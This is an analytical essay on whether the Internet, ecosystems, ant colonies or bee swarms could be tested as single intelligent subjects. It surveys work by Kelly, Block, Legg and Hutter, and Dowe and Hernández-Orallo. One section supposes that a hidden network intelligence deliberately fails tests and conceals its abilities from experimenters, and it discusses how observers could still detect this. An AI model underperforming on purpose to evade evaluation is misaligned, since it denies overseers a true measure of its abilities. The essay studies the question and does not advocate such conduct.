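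It had 150 pages, one for each of the most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts. Each page showed its noun and a list of ten others, and visitors had to click on the one they associated with it most strongly, which took them to that noun's page. A visitor who disliked all ten could ask for more. The links between pages began with small random strengths, so the first lists were nonsense. After every click, the program changed the strengths and put the strongest links at the top.

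It used three rules to strengthen links. Under the frequency rule, a click from one noun to another added 1 to the link between them in that direction. The transitivity rule added 0.5 to a link that would have saved the visitor a step. For example, someone who went from "cat" to "mouse" and then to "cheese" strengthened the link from "cat" to "cheese". The symmetry rule added 0.3 to the reverse link for each click. Bollen and Heylighen intended the last two rules to suggest new links, which visitors could take up or ignore.

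They ran the experiment twice in 1995, according to the Principia Cybernetica website, using symmetry only in the second run. They estimated that about 600 people took part each time, leaving after about ten clicks on average. At first, the word "mind" had links to "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After 600 clicks across the whole web, its list began with "thought", "idea" and "research", though "law" and "light" remained from the random start. By 4,200 clicks, the list began with "thought", "idea", "knowledge", "view" and "education". Most of the words had sensible neighbours by 2,500 clicks, a small number for a web with 22,500 possible links.

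The web also developed groups of words that nobody had specified. An analysis of the second run found nine, including one for time ("century", "evening", "week") and one for control ("authority", "power", "influence"). The largest contained about a third of the grouped words and was about thinking, though it also included the word "side".

The program did more than count the votes of visitors who already knew that thoughts belong with minds and had been asked to choose the strongest association. At least six of the twenty strongest links in the second run first gained strength from transitivity or symmetry, before visitors began to choose them directly. The program had combined different people's choices into suggestions that none of them had made, and later visitors agreed with those suggestions.

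The design could also have produced a self-fulfilling result. Visitors tended to choose words near the top of the list, which kept those words near the top. In the first run, most paths soon led into one group of closely linked words, so the network had few visitors to learn from on pages outside it. Symmetry reduced this problem by creating links that led out of the group. In a later paper, *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, Bollen and Heylighen compared the final link strengths of the two runs and found a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match. The random starting points clearly did not determine the whole result, but two runs with different rules are too few to show how reliable the method is.

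Bollen and Heylighen then trained twenty webs with a simulated visitor whose associations they knew exactly. The webs had an average correlation of 0.82 with those associations and 0.79 with one another. This shows that the rules can recover a set of associations from clicks alone. It does not show that the webs had captured what human visitors think, because they had taken the simulated visitor's associations from the results of the original experiment.

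In *Learning Webs* (1996), Bollen and Heylighen suggested that similar rules across the whole Web might produce an intelligent network, something like a global brain. Their experiment is modest evidence for this. The web of nouns learned which words belong together, but it used this only to sort its lists and could not have pursued any other goal. It also had designers, who chose the three rules and the size of every bonus. To extend the method to the real Web, people would have had to change the protocol that browsers and servers use, so that a server could find out which two pages a visitor had come from. Online shops that list what other customers also bought use a related idea, but someone has to install it there too. Engineers are now building Hebb's rule into AI agents as well. *HeLa-Mem* (2026) uses it in the agents' memory to connect items that belong together but are not similar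 in meaning.

### Selfish parts that learn together

Watson, Mills and Buckley (2011), in *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components*, argue that a network acquires a learning rule without anyone designing it whenever its parts act in their own interest and can change how much they depend on one another.

Each part in their model, which they call an agent, is in one of two states, +1 or −1. These could stand for two ways to vote or two goods to trade. An agent's payoff is

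u_i = Σ_j w_ij · s_i · s_j

where s_i is its own state, s_j is another agent's, and w_ij is the strength of the connection between them. The sum runs over all the other agents. A positive connection rewards two agents for matching and a negative one rewards them for differing. Each agent chooses the state that pays best, given what the others are doing. It usually cannot satisfy all its connections, just as someone cannot dress like all her friends if they dress differently from one another.

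The agents can also slowly change their connections, and they do this selfishly too. Suppose two agents are both at +1 but the connection between them is −0.2, so each loses 0.2 by matching. If one raises the connection to −0.1, it loses only 0.1. A selfish agent therefore raises a connection when the two states match and, by the same reasoning, lowers it when they differ, which is what Hebb's rule prescribes. Each agent only improves its own present situation, but the changes give the network a memory without any agent intending it, because they make the network's present arrangement more likely to return.

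By itself, this would lock in whatever arrangement came first. But Watson and colleagues also randomised all the states from time to time and let the agents settle again. Over many rounds, the network reached many arrangements, and the connections changed a little in each.

In one test, a hundred agents formed twenty groups of five. Connections had a strength of 1 within a group and 0.01 between groups, so the best arrangement was for all hundred agents to make the same choice. They hardly ever found it. Once the five members of a group agreed, each gained 4 from the other four and could get at most 0.95 from the ninety-five agents outside, so no agent could gain by switching alone. With two choices for each group, the network could get stuck in about a million arrangements, only two of which were best.

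With the original connections, the agents reached one of the best arrangements in 0.08 per cent of rounds. After 150 rounds of selfish changes to the connections, they did so in 95.8 per cent. Watson and colleagues scored every arrangement by the original connections, which the agents could add to but not remove, so the agents could not raise their scores by redefining success. On average, the network first reached a best arrangement after 76 rounds, compared with about 1,010 when the connections could not change. The changes therefore helped before there was a best arrangement to memorise, so memorisation alone cannot explain the improvement. The researchers' explanation is that the connections retain features that many arrangements share, and can combine them in ways that have not yet occurred.

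This could explain a good deal of the levelling of Internet traffic. Suppose millions of programs can each choose to run by day or by night. Those that share a crowded cable work better if they run at different times, and each gradually interacts more with the partners that suit it. Outages and holidays repeatedly disrupt the arrangement. The programs might become very good at avoiding one another, and the daily swing in traffic would shrink although no program had that goal. After a new regulation, they might settle back into a similar pattern.

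But the network only gets better at producing what already suits its parts. If level traffic stopped suiting the programs, nothing in the model would maintain it. The model is also a weak test of intelligence, because its fixed connections pose the same problem in every round. After 200 rounds, the network of twenty groups settled almost only in the best arrangements. If the problem then changed, such strong habits could presumably hinder it.

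The model also makes assumptions that the Internet may not meet. The original connections are symmetric, so if one agent gains from matching another, the other gains equally. Watson and colleagues note that this does not fit a predator and its prey, and it does not fit a spammer and a spam filter. Without symmetry, the states may cycle and never settle, and some agent may always have a reason to leave the arrangement with the highest total payoff. The agents' states must also change much faster than their connections, and the disturbances must be large enough to expose the network to different arrangements. Measurements are needed to determine whether real computer networks meet these conditions.

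### Ecosystems that remember

Ecosystems pose the same puzzle as the Internet. Natural selection acts on the animals and plants in a forest, but forests do not usually reproduce, so it cannot favour forests that are better organised as a whole. Yet when Power and colleagues simulated communities of species whose effects on one another could evolve, the communities acquired memories. Species that were abundant at the same time evolved to compete less with each other, which made it easier for them to be abundant together again, like the pages for umbrellas and taxis.

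A simulated community could return to any of several past compositions from a random start. It could also restore a past composition from a few of the species in it. If a starting mixture resembled two past compositions, the community settled into the closer one. It had learned this without any selection between communities. *Individual and global adaptation in networks* (Watson, 2012) extends the same principles to genetic and social networks.

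Bali and Lombok may be a real example. Birds can cross the narrow strait between them, yet the two islands have kept distinct sets of birds. Some ecologists have conjectured that the species on each island evolved together into a community that resists newcomers from the other, but Power and colleagues regard this as unsettled. Their simulations also show that memory can be dangerous, because a community with several stable states may suddenly collapse from one into another and may not return to its earlier state when the pressure that caused the collapse is removed.

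### What would select for a mind?

A brain works as a whole because animals with badly organised brains tended to leave fewer descendants. There is only one Internet, it has no descendants, and no more intelligent rival has ever replaced it. Presumably only a tiny fraction of the ways to connect several billion machines would produce a mind. Without a process like natural selection to search for one, finding it would take extraordinary luck.

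Kelly instead uses the missing ancestors to argue that an intelligent Internet might have no instinct to survive, and for all we know might want someone to turn it off. He also says we do not know whether anyone could program a network of this size to think, and he finds it even less probable that intelligence would organise itself so quickly out of "such an adhoc mess".

The history of engineering seems to support him. Skilled people tried for decades to build a thinking machine and found it very hard, so it would be odd if others had built one by accident while making a network to carry messages. Evolution weakens this argument, because it produced brains without any engineers. But natural selection acted on whole animals, and engineers eventually made progress by training programs, measuring the errors in their output and correcting their connections. Both processes repeatedly tested the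 performance of the whole, whereas nobody tests the Internet as a whole for intelligence.

Watson, Power and their colleagues have partly answered this. They refuted the general claim that a whole can become organised only if something selects among wholes. But they obtained only memory, recognition and better compromises among the parts. These are components of intelligence, and nobody has shown that together they would produce an agent with a goal of its own.

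Another reply is that the Internet does undergo selection, though in pieces. People abandon slow services and useless websites, and copy the ones that work. Bollen and Heylighen thought of their own rules this way, with transitivity and symmetry supplying variety and visitors' clicks selecting from it. This selection favours whatever is useful to people. It could make the whole network more coherent where that helps users, for example by making services easier to combine, but it would not favour a change that helped only the network.

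The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes seriously the idea that the Internet could become superintelligent by a more gradual route. *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to his book *Superintelligence*, describes networks of people becoming more capable through better communication, better incentives, less bureaucratic failure and better ways to pool information. People make these improvements deliberately and test at least some of them, so this route needs much less luck.

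Kelly thinks a search might find something closer to the small cognitive gestures of an insect than to a full mind. Such a modest capacity would take less selection to produce, and the networks in Watson's model arguably already have one.

Goertzel largely accepts the objection, and his own scheme depends on a program that someone builds. But he adds that the builders could have made this program for some other purpose. It might be an artificial scientist, built to make discoveries with human researchers online, and still have the same effect on the rest of the net. A group of AI agents with complementary skills might also have this effect. The builders would have tested the program thoroughly, so its own intelligence would not depend on luck, but they would have had no reason to test what was forming around it.

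## What signs would show that a network is intelligent?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the most explicit attempt to test the whole Internet. In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* (2008), he proposed that the world's connected computers form a superorganism, a body whose parts can also get by on their own, like bees in a hive. He wanted evidence to be able to refute the idea, so he split it into four claims of increasing strength. The first is that people have manufactured a superorganism, and the others add, one at a time, that it is autonomous, smart and conscious. Kelly treated these as stages of growth that blur into one another, and his hunch was that the network had passed through the first two and was entering the third.

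### Four levels and the evidence for them

Kelly's signs of the first level are a boundary, growth and a metabolism. A device belongs to the superorganism while it communicates with the rest, so a laptop leaves during a flight and rejoins at the airport. The superorganism was growing by about 66 per cent a year. The most efficient common servers of 2005 used 11 watts per kilogram, close to the 1 to 10 he gives for living cells at rest. He predicted that the network would keep growing, its data would flow around the planet with daily use, and its metabolism would approach that of an organism.

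The network has kept growing, and its traffic follows the sun, but power per kilogram is poor evidence of life. A sixty-kilogram refrigerator that draws 120 watts uses 2 watts per kilogram, well within the range for cells. Kelly himself calls this level almost trivial, and someone who thinks of the Internet as only equipment can accept all of it.

The second level requires some degree of self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance, self-improvement or control over goals. Kelly's main evidence is a change in traffic. Telephone calls in the Bell era arrived more or less independently, so the number per minute stayed fairly close to the average. Internet traffic is scale-invariant, meaning that it comes in bursts whether measured over a second or an hour. Kelly attributes this to feedback between the network's parts. He also reports that disturbances caused by heavy congestion resemble the irregular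 beats of a diseased heart, though he grants that researchers dispute whether the system is making its own traffic more efficient.

A more ordinary explanation for the bursts is that most files are small and a few are enormous. When many computers send such files at once, the total traffic is bursty at every scale, even if no computer reacts to any other. The Internet also contains feedback, but we know where much of it came from. For example, computers slow down when their packets go missing because engineers wrote that rule in the 1980s, after the early network had jammed. Kelly also mentions attacks in which up to a million hijacked computers flood a single target, but he says a master computer directs them, and a person normally operates that computer.

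He predicted more scale-invariant patterns, more stabilising feedback and more autonomous traffic management within ten years. The last prediction has largely come true, since software now moves traffic between cables and data centres without an engineer approving each change. But one of his examples of feedback has mostly disappeared. Computers that shared an Ethernet cable used to back off when two transmitted at once, but switches now give each computer its own link. Engineers made both changes, and neither is strong evidence about whether the network governs itself.

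At the third level, Kelly asks what a network as smart as a rat would do. It would seek energy, hoard resources, find shelter, resist parasites and learn. He finds most of this in "el Goog", his collective name for Google, Amazon and the other cloud services. Google had learned to spell from people who spell well. El Goog was building power plants where energy was cheap and attracting clever employees, whose work brought in more money. He predicted that it would learn more languages, answer more questions, anticipate more of what we do, process more of our money, create more wealth and become harder to turn off.

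These predictions have done very well, but they would have done just as well if the network were only a successful product. Growing companies also look for cheap power and good staff. We can write the problem as a rule for updating one's odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the network is intelligent ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose someone puts the odds of an intelligent network at 1 to 1,000. If online translation was 95 per cent likely to improve with or without such a network, its improvement doesn't change the odds. But suppose the daily swing in traffic recovers from the ban on night-time discounts by some new route, and nobody can find a company behind it. If that is fifty times more likely with an intelligent network than without one, the odds rise to 1 to 20. These figures are invented, but they show why one strange event could be stronger evidence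 than a dozen confirmed forecasts. By 2011 Kelly himself had given up part of the comparison with a rat. He wrote that the net has no direct need to fight for energy, so gathering resources might not be a key sign.

Kelly offers an anomaly from 2002 as a possible sign of the fourth level, consciousness. Researchers sorted some 300 million packets by origin and examined the very small share that were malformed. About 5 per cent of these came from neither known kinds of attack nor known bugs. Kelly allows that undiscovered bugs or hackers with obscure aims might explain them, but suggests that such a packet could also be "an emergent signal".

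A failing memory chip can corrupt a packet, and so can a software bug that nobody has listed. "Unknown" here means that the researchers had no category that fit. The packets would become interesting if those from unrelated machines shared a form and the machines that received them then behaved differently. Even that would be evidence of communication, not of experience, so it belongs at the third level if anywhere. For the fourth level, Kelly predicts that the network will develop a map of itself that helps to control it, and a sense of what is other than itself.

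### Listening for a signal

In 2011 *The Search for Internet Intelligence* named two obstacles to detecting intelligence in the internet. Human intelligence fills the network with signals that a searcher would have to filter out, and nobody has defined what the searcher is looking for. Kelly thought the second problem much harder, and he saw that the first depends on it, because we cannot filter out human intelligence until we know what should be left. He asked computer scientists, programmers and experts on cognition to help him and the neuroscientist David Eagleman work out a research programme. The manifesto describes no experiment and reports no results.

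He named his search after SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, but recognised that its methods would not transfer to the Internet, where every signal is artificial. Radio astronomers look for anything that stands out from the noise of a lifeless sky, and they can put off defining intelligence because any artificial signal would be enormous news.

In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) explain more exactly what would stand out, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would print a message. A pulsar's regular ticking has very low complexity, since a short program can repeat a pulse forever. Random noise has very high complexity, because no program for it is much shorter than the noise. A language lies between the two, because its later parts depend on earlier parts without merely repeating them.

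This filter is sensible for searching the sky, but it is useless on the Internet because billions of ordinary emails would pass it. It would also miss most web traffic, which is now encrypted and looks like noise to anyone without the key. A searcher on Earth does have one advantage over astronomers, because she can act on the network and see how it responds within seconds, while a reply from another star would take years.

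The simplest approach is to ask the network. Allen Tough, who studied the search for extraterrestrials, suggested to Kelly that an Internet intelligence might have its own web page explaining how it came into being, or that people could post an invitation for it to reveal itself. Kelly doubted that a new consciousness would begin by publishing its biography, though he ended his essay by inviting el Goog to email him. Such a web page would be weak evidence in any case, because a person or a chatbot could easily write one.

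### Turing's test and the silent mind

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that we credit a machine with intelligence if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person cannot tell which is which. Judges make mistakes in both directions. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that picked out words such as "father" and returned stock questions about them, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter report in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that a judge in one contest took a human being for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

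Before we can judge a network by its answers, we have to know who or what is giving them. A question typed into the Internet goes to a particular person or program, and a good answer is evidence about that person or program rather than about the network. Block makes this point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies if there is a sensible person at the other end but can't produce them itself. Chatbots have made the problem worse, because even a reply that no human wrote now tells us only about one program on the network.

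Even if a network as a whole were intelligent, it might not converse with us. We cannot read the signals that pass between our own nerve cells, and a network might likewise be unable to read the emails that pass between its users. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Turing offered his test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one. A network's silence would therefore be very weak evidence against its intelligence.

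A slow mind would also do badly in a conversational test. Kelly recalls the Ents in *The Lord of the Rings*, who take hours to say hello. If a network needed a week to respond to each remark, a conversation of fifty exchanges would last most of a year, and a judge who gave up after an hour would conclude that there was no mind there. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a similar mistake about a human being, Kate Allatt. Others assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking.

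### A machine that only looks things up

The errors discussed so far are mostly cases where a test would miss a mind. Block argues that something with no intelligence at all could also behave well enough to pass, and that a longer or stricter conversation would not rule this out.

Block's machine stores every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party always responds sensibly. A large team of programmers writes the list in advance, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth from one of them, continuing this way until the hour is up. The judge seems to be talking to Aunt Bertha, but the machine has "the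 intelligence of a toaster", and the credit for any good joke it makes belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Our ordinary judgements do seem to work this way. Someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once appears to be a genius until we learn that he copies each one's moves against the other. Block does not require a system to work as we do, and he would call Martians intelligent if they wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, even if their brains processed information quite differently. He claims only that some processes are too poor to count as intelligent, and admits that he cannot say exactly what richer processes need to have.

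There are two replies to Block. *Behaviorism and psychologism* locates the machine's lack of intelligence in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Legg and Hutter accept the machine as intelligent if it succeeds in a huge range of situations, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They are right under this report's definition of intelligence, though Jones still seems to be cheating.

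The table's size makes the dispute less urgent. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time from a set of 95, which allows

95^500 ≈ 7.3 × 10^988

different remarks. Most are gibberish, so he restricts the judge to common words with a few invented ones and some punctuation. His rough estimate is that 3.3 × 10^367 remarks remain. The machine needs only one reply to each, but it must be ready for every remark the judge might make next. Over fifty exchanges the number of branches is therefore about

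(10^367)^50 = 10^(367 × 50) = 10^18,350

McDermott gives the figure as 10^17,500, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, the smallest unit of volume physicists normally use. Even if the judge had only ten possible remarks each time, fifty exchanges would require 10^50 branches, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

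Block accepts that his machine, a stored table of replies, could not exist in our world. He replies that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that the whole table could fit inside a head, and that he needs only a possible case to refute a definition. That seems fair as a point about the meaning of "intelligence". McDermott doubts that the table would be unintelligent even if it could exist. If a program could model a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle work out all its replies beforehand and store them. The table would then be a faster form of the same program, and it isn't obvious that the conversion would remove its intelligence.

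A table of responses to every possible history would not fit on this planet, so a network that copes with an open-ended variety of situations must be doing something cleverer than looking up complete histories. But a small table can handle a limited set of situations. A search engine that finds a stranger's old answer to a question is repeating that stranger's intelligence, and twenty contingency plans can deal with twenty kinds of cable failure. If a network kept its traffic level only during the kinds of trouble that engineers had prepared for, this would be evidence of the engineers' good preparation. A test of the network's own intelligence would need obstacles that are new, and different enough from one another that nobody could have written down the responses beforehand.

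### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action based on the agent's past observations, actions and rewards. An environment, μ, is a similar rule for the agent's next observation and reward. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. For example, a game might last a hundred rounds and give a reward of 0.01 for each correct guess at how many heads two fair coins will show. An agent that always guesses one head can expect to be right half the time, so its V is 0.5.

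K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit. Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earns the full reward in the third and nothing in the others scores 1/32, or about 0.03. A generalist that earns half the reward in each scores about 0.20. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, would also score very low because it is a specialist.

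The number has several problems even for ordinary programs. No procedure can calculate K for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes a practical test difficult to build. Program length also depends on the computer language, so changing the language can alter which of two agents scores higher. The weights come from Occam's razor, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects as a justification, though it supports the wide range of environments.

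A network raises a more basic problem than these. Before anyone can calculate V, somebody has to decide which signals are the agent's observations, which are its actions and what rewards it. In a chess program, these are already defined. On the Internet they are not, so one observer might count each router's choice of path as an action and congestion as an observation. Another might include the order of search results, and a third might include what users type.

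The choice of reward matters even more. Suppose the daily swing in traffic falls from 40 per cent of the average to 10 per cent. If we define the reward as one minus the swing, the network earns 0.9. If we define it as the swing itself, the same behaviour earns 0.1. If we can choose any reward, we can make anything look intelligent, since even a boulder gets a perfect score when the reward is for staying still. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the world, and they treat it as part of the environment for convenience. That is harmless when the tester also supplies the reward. But nobody knows what would count as a reward for the Internet, and working it out from behaviour requires first showing that the network is an agent with some goal, which is what formal tests of agency are for.

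The formula also depends on how the agent would do in many environments, but there is only one Internet, in one world. An observer can wait to see how it responds as conditions change, but she cannot give it a test of her choosing, such as a game of chess.

### Tests for subjects of unknown speed

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to make the idea practical in 2010 with an "anytime test". The subject starts with very simple tasks at a very fast pace. The tasks get harder when it does well, and the pace slows when it does badly. The tester can stop at any time, but the result becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The final score reflects how complex a task the subject can handle and how fast, rather than an average over all environments.

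In their later paper, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a prototype test that gave people and some simple learning programs the same exercises, displayed differently for each. The people did not clearly do better than the programs. The researchers took this to mean that the prototype failed to measure intelligence properly. They noted that it used simple patterns, had no social tasks and did not adapt to its subject as the full design would.

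The paper then generalises the test. The tester keeps the task fixed and varies the conditions, such as how long she shows the information, how long she waits for a response and how fine the detail is. These conditions matter a great deal. For example, a chimpanzee called Ayumu can note the positions of nine numerals that appear for 60 milliseconds, which is too short for many people to catch even one. In each round the tester picks a task and a set of conditions based on earlier results, runs the trial and records the score. The subject's true score is the best it would achieve under any conditions.

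Starting with short trials and doubling their length each time makes it feasible to look for slow minds. Twenty-five doublings lengthen the trial from one second to 388 days, and the whole series lasts a little over two years. But one success might be luck, and a hundred trials at the slowest pace would take more than a century.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo rank tests by how much the tester knows at the start. In the easiest case, she knows the right speed and level of detail, the channel through which the subject communicates, what it finds rewarding and which thing is the subject. Harder cases remove these one by one, until she has none of them and must search her surroundings for something to test. Testing for an unrecognised mind in the Internet would belong at this hardest level. Experimenters who test ant colonies or human teams have an easier task because they at least know which animals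 or people they are testing. At the hardest level, intelligence may also belong only to a group of agents as a whole, so a tester could find every member and still overlook the intelligent group.

In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) warn against deciding in advance whether to test the parts or the whole, since testing each drone separately reveals little about a swarm. They would also profile how well a system takes in, stores and uses information to reach its goals, rather than ask whether it is conscious. Such a profile is easier to measure than consciousness, and a network could have a rich one whether or not it felt anything.

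A test of this kind can only establish a minimum level of ability, because a network that does badly under every condition tried might do better under others. The test could also overestimate the network's ability, since a long test with rewards might train the subject. With the Internet, the users and engineers would learn too. After two years of artificial disturbances, they would be better at dealing with them, and the tester might credit the network with a skill she had taught the people.

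### Disturbing the network's map of itself

A test that did not depend on speed or language would be useful, and Kelly suggests one. Psychologists test whether a baby or an ape recognises itself in a mirror. Kelly reasons that a mind must have a representation of itself to do this, so we should look in the network for a constantly updated map of what is inside the network and what is outside it. The map would probably be spread over many machines. If disturbing the map also disturbed the rest of the network, that would be a sign that the network was using it.

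The Internet already passes this test through ordinary routing. Each router has a table of which neighbour leads to which addresses, and together these tables form a rough, distributed map. In February 2008 a telecommunications company in Pakistan tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally announced to the rest of the world that it was the best route to the site. Routers elsewhere accepted the announcement, and much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours until engineers intervened. Disturbing the map had disrupted the network, but nobody would take this as a sign of selfhood.

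The test also needs a second part, in which researchers introduce an error into the network's suspected map of itself. They would then see whether the network detects the mismatch with its real condition and repairs the map by means that no engineer installed. They would also have to introduce equally large errors elsewhere, to check whether the network responds differently to errors in the map. Hospitals and banks could reasonably object to such tests on the live Internet, because the errors might disrupt their services. A smaller copy would be safer, but it might lack an ability that belongs to the whole network. Researchers would also have to find the map first, and it could be a pattern across millions of machines with no recognisable form.

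Passing this test would show that the network models itself and relies on that model. Kelly places the test at the conscious level, but he says the network need not be aware of the model, so the test is still relevant to intelligence.

### If the network did not want to be found

Tough suggested to Kelly that an Internet intelligence might have firmly decided not to reveal itself. He also thought it might be undecided, in which case a friendly invitation could persuade it to come forward. Kelly expected a new mind to be too much like a baby to make such plans, at least at first.

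Block distinguishes the capacity for intelligent action from the disposition to act intelligently. A machine might be intelligent but not disposed to act intelligently, because it believes that doing so is against its interests. It still has the capacity, in that it would act intelligently if it wanted to. Tests measure what a subject does, so they can detect this capacity only if the subject is willing to show it.

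A network that wished to hide could deliberately fail all the tests above. It could leave the judge's questions unanswered. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent that could earn 0.9 in an environment but chooses to earn 0.1 has a V of 0.1. The adaptive test would respond to poor results with slower and easier tasks, but the network could fail those too. It could also leave a damaged map unrepaired until an engineer fixed it.

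But hiding takes more ability than most of these tests look for. The network would have to know that people were watching and what they would find suspicious. It would also have to give something up. If it wanted to keep traffic level, for example, it could not do so and stay perfectly disguised, because the levelling would show on a traffic graph. A network that hid only from experimenters might also behave differently outside their tests, so an observer could look at what happens when a ship's anchor accidentally cuts a cable, or at traffic records that were copied and stored offline before the search began.

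She cannot count a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment, because a network with no intelligence would also ignore invitations and fail tests. If every failure to find a mind were taken to show that it was hiding well, no result could count against the idea, and Kelly had asked for a claim that could turn out to be false.

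## Have scattered collectives been tested as single subjects?

Ant colonies have to choose where to live, and biologists have used that choice to test whole colonies much as psychologists test people.

The usual subjects are ants of the genus *Temnothorax*, which are a few millimetres long and nest in rock crevices or hollow acorns. When their nest breaks, scouts look for another. A scout is more likely to bring nestmates to a good site than to a poor one. The nestmates then do the same, and more and more ants gather at the better site until the workers carry the brood there. An experimenter can trigger a move at any time by destroying the old nest, and can also separate one worker from the colony to see which nest it picks.

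### Decoys and crowded choices

Suppose someone is choosing between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one close to it. A landlord shows her a third flat, which costs as much as the expensive one but is further from work. She doesn't want it, but it makes the expensive flat look like good value, so she takes that one. Economists would call her choice irrational, because nothing about the first two flats has changed. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, honeybees and hummingbirds make the same mistake when choosing nectar.

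Ants like dark nests with narrow entrances. If one nest is darker and the other has the narrower entrance, neither is better in every way, and a decoy can be a slightly worse copy of either. Edwards and Pratt gave 26 colonies this kind of choice, and the decoys did not change the colonies' preferences. But the researchers did not test individual ants, so the result could not show whether colonies were more consistent than their members.

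In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave isolated worker ants and intact colonies the same difficult choice between two nests, with and without an unattractive decoy. The lone ants switched their preference between the two nests depending on the decoy they had met, while the colonies kept the same preference with or without a decoy.

The likely reason is that a lone ant has to visit several nests and compare them, so the decoy can distort the comparison. In a colony, a scout typically knows only one site and responds to its quality. Scouts that find the decoy recruit few nestmates, and scouts at the other two sites are unaffected. *Temnothorax* workers can compare nests, but *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which each ant simply accepts a nest if it is good enough and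 otherwise keeps searching. This rule alone reproduces the choices of real colonies, so a colony's consistency may come more from each ant's limited knowledge than from any cleverness.

Lone ants also struggle when there are many nests to inspect. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, describe an earlier experiment in which ants chose between one good and one poor nest, and then among four of each. With eight nests, the lone ants' choices were closer to chance, but the colonies chose as well as before.

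In their own experiment, they offered lone ants and colonies a good nest, a poor nest, or both, and timed the move. Having both nests should slow down a subject that compares them, but speed up one that takes whichever option first gathers enough support. In the second case, if a colony would need 140 minutes to settle in the good nest on a given day and 110 to settle in the poor one, it would move into the poor one after 110 minutes.

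Lone ants took longer to decide with two nests than with one, while colonies decided faster with two. If a colony's decision is a race between nests to build support, a poor nest should beat a good one mainly when support for it builds unusually fast. As expected, colonies that chose the poor nest over a good one decided faster than colonies that had only a poor nest. When choosing between two nests, colonies were about as accurate as lone ants, picking the poor nest in 18 per cent of choices compared with 16 per cent for lone ants.

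The comparison is unfair to the lone ants in one respect, because workers rarely have to choose a home by themselves and natural selection has not shaped them to do it well. Even so, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) found in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* that single ants did better than colonies when the two options were easy to tell apart. Recruitment is a plausible cause, because it amplifies small early differences. Sasaki (2013) notes in *Psychology of a superorganism* that this kind of feedback can lock a group into a poor choice, and *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* describes colonies as immune to irrational choices only in "some situations".

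*The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies* treated the colony even more plainly as one subject. Researchers warmed ten colonies, each with 36 workers and 18 larvae, to various temperatures between 28 and 45 °C. They counted a colony as responding if at least 90 per cent of it left the nest for 30 seconds or more. The chance of a response rose with temperature along the S-shaped curve that psychologists get when they ask a person whether she heard a faint tone, with a threshold at about 34 °C. The threshold depended on colony size, so it was not simply the temperature at which a single ant leaves.

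### Do swarms obey the laws of perception?

Psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that our senses follow fairly simple laws. Weber's law is about the smallest difference that a subject can detect. Someone who can only just tell 100 grams from 105 will need a difference of about ten grams when the weights are around 200. In symbols,

w = Δv / v̄

where v̄ is the average strength of the two stimuli, Δv is the smallest difference the subject can reliably detect, and w stays the same as v̄ changes. Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, asked whether a honeybee swarm choosing a home would obey this law and two others. They answered with a computer model based on field observations, and timed no real swarms.

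In the model, as in life, a scout that likes a site dances to recruit others and gives stop signals to scouts that are dancing for a different site. The share of scouts committed to site i, written x_i, changes at the rate

dx_i/dt = γ_i·x_u − α_i·x_i + ρ_i·x_u·x_i − Σ_j β_ji·x_j·x_i

Here x_u is the share of uncommitted scouts. The four terms stand for scouts that discover the site, abandon it, are recruited by a dancer, or give up after stop signals from supporters of the other sites, j. Discovery, recruitment and stop signals increase in proportion to a site's quality, and abandonment becomes rarer. The swarm has decided when 80 per cent of it supports one site.

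Reina and colleagues tested each pair of sites a hundred times and looked for the difference in quality at which the swarm picked the better site in three runs out of four. This difference grew in proportion to the average quality of the sites, consistent with Weber's law. Larger swarms detected smaller differences. On the researchers' fitted curve, the smallest detectable difference is about 2.9 units of quality for ten bees and about 0.17 for a thousand, with sites typically worth around ten units.

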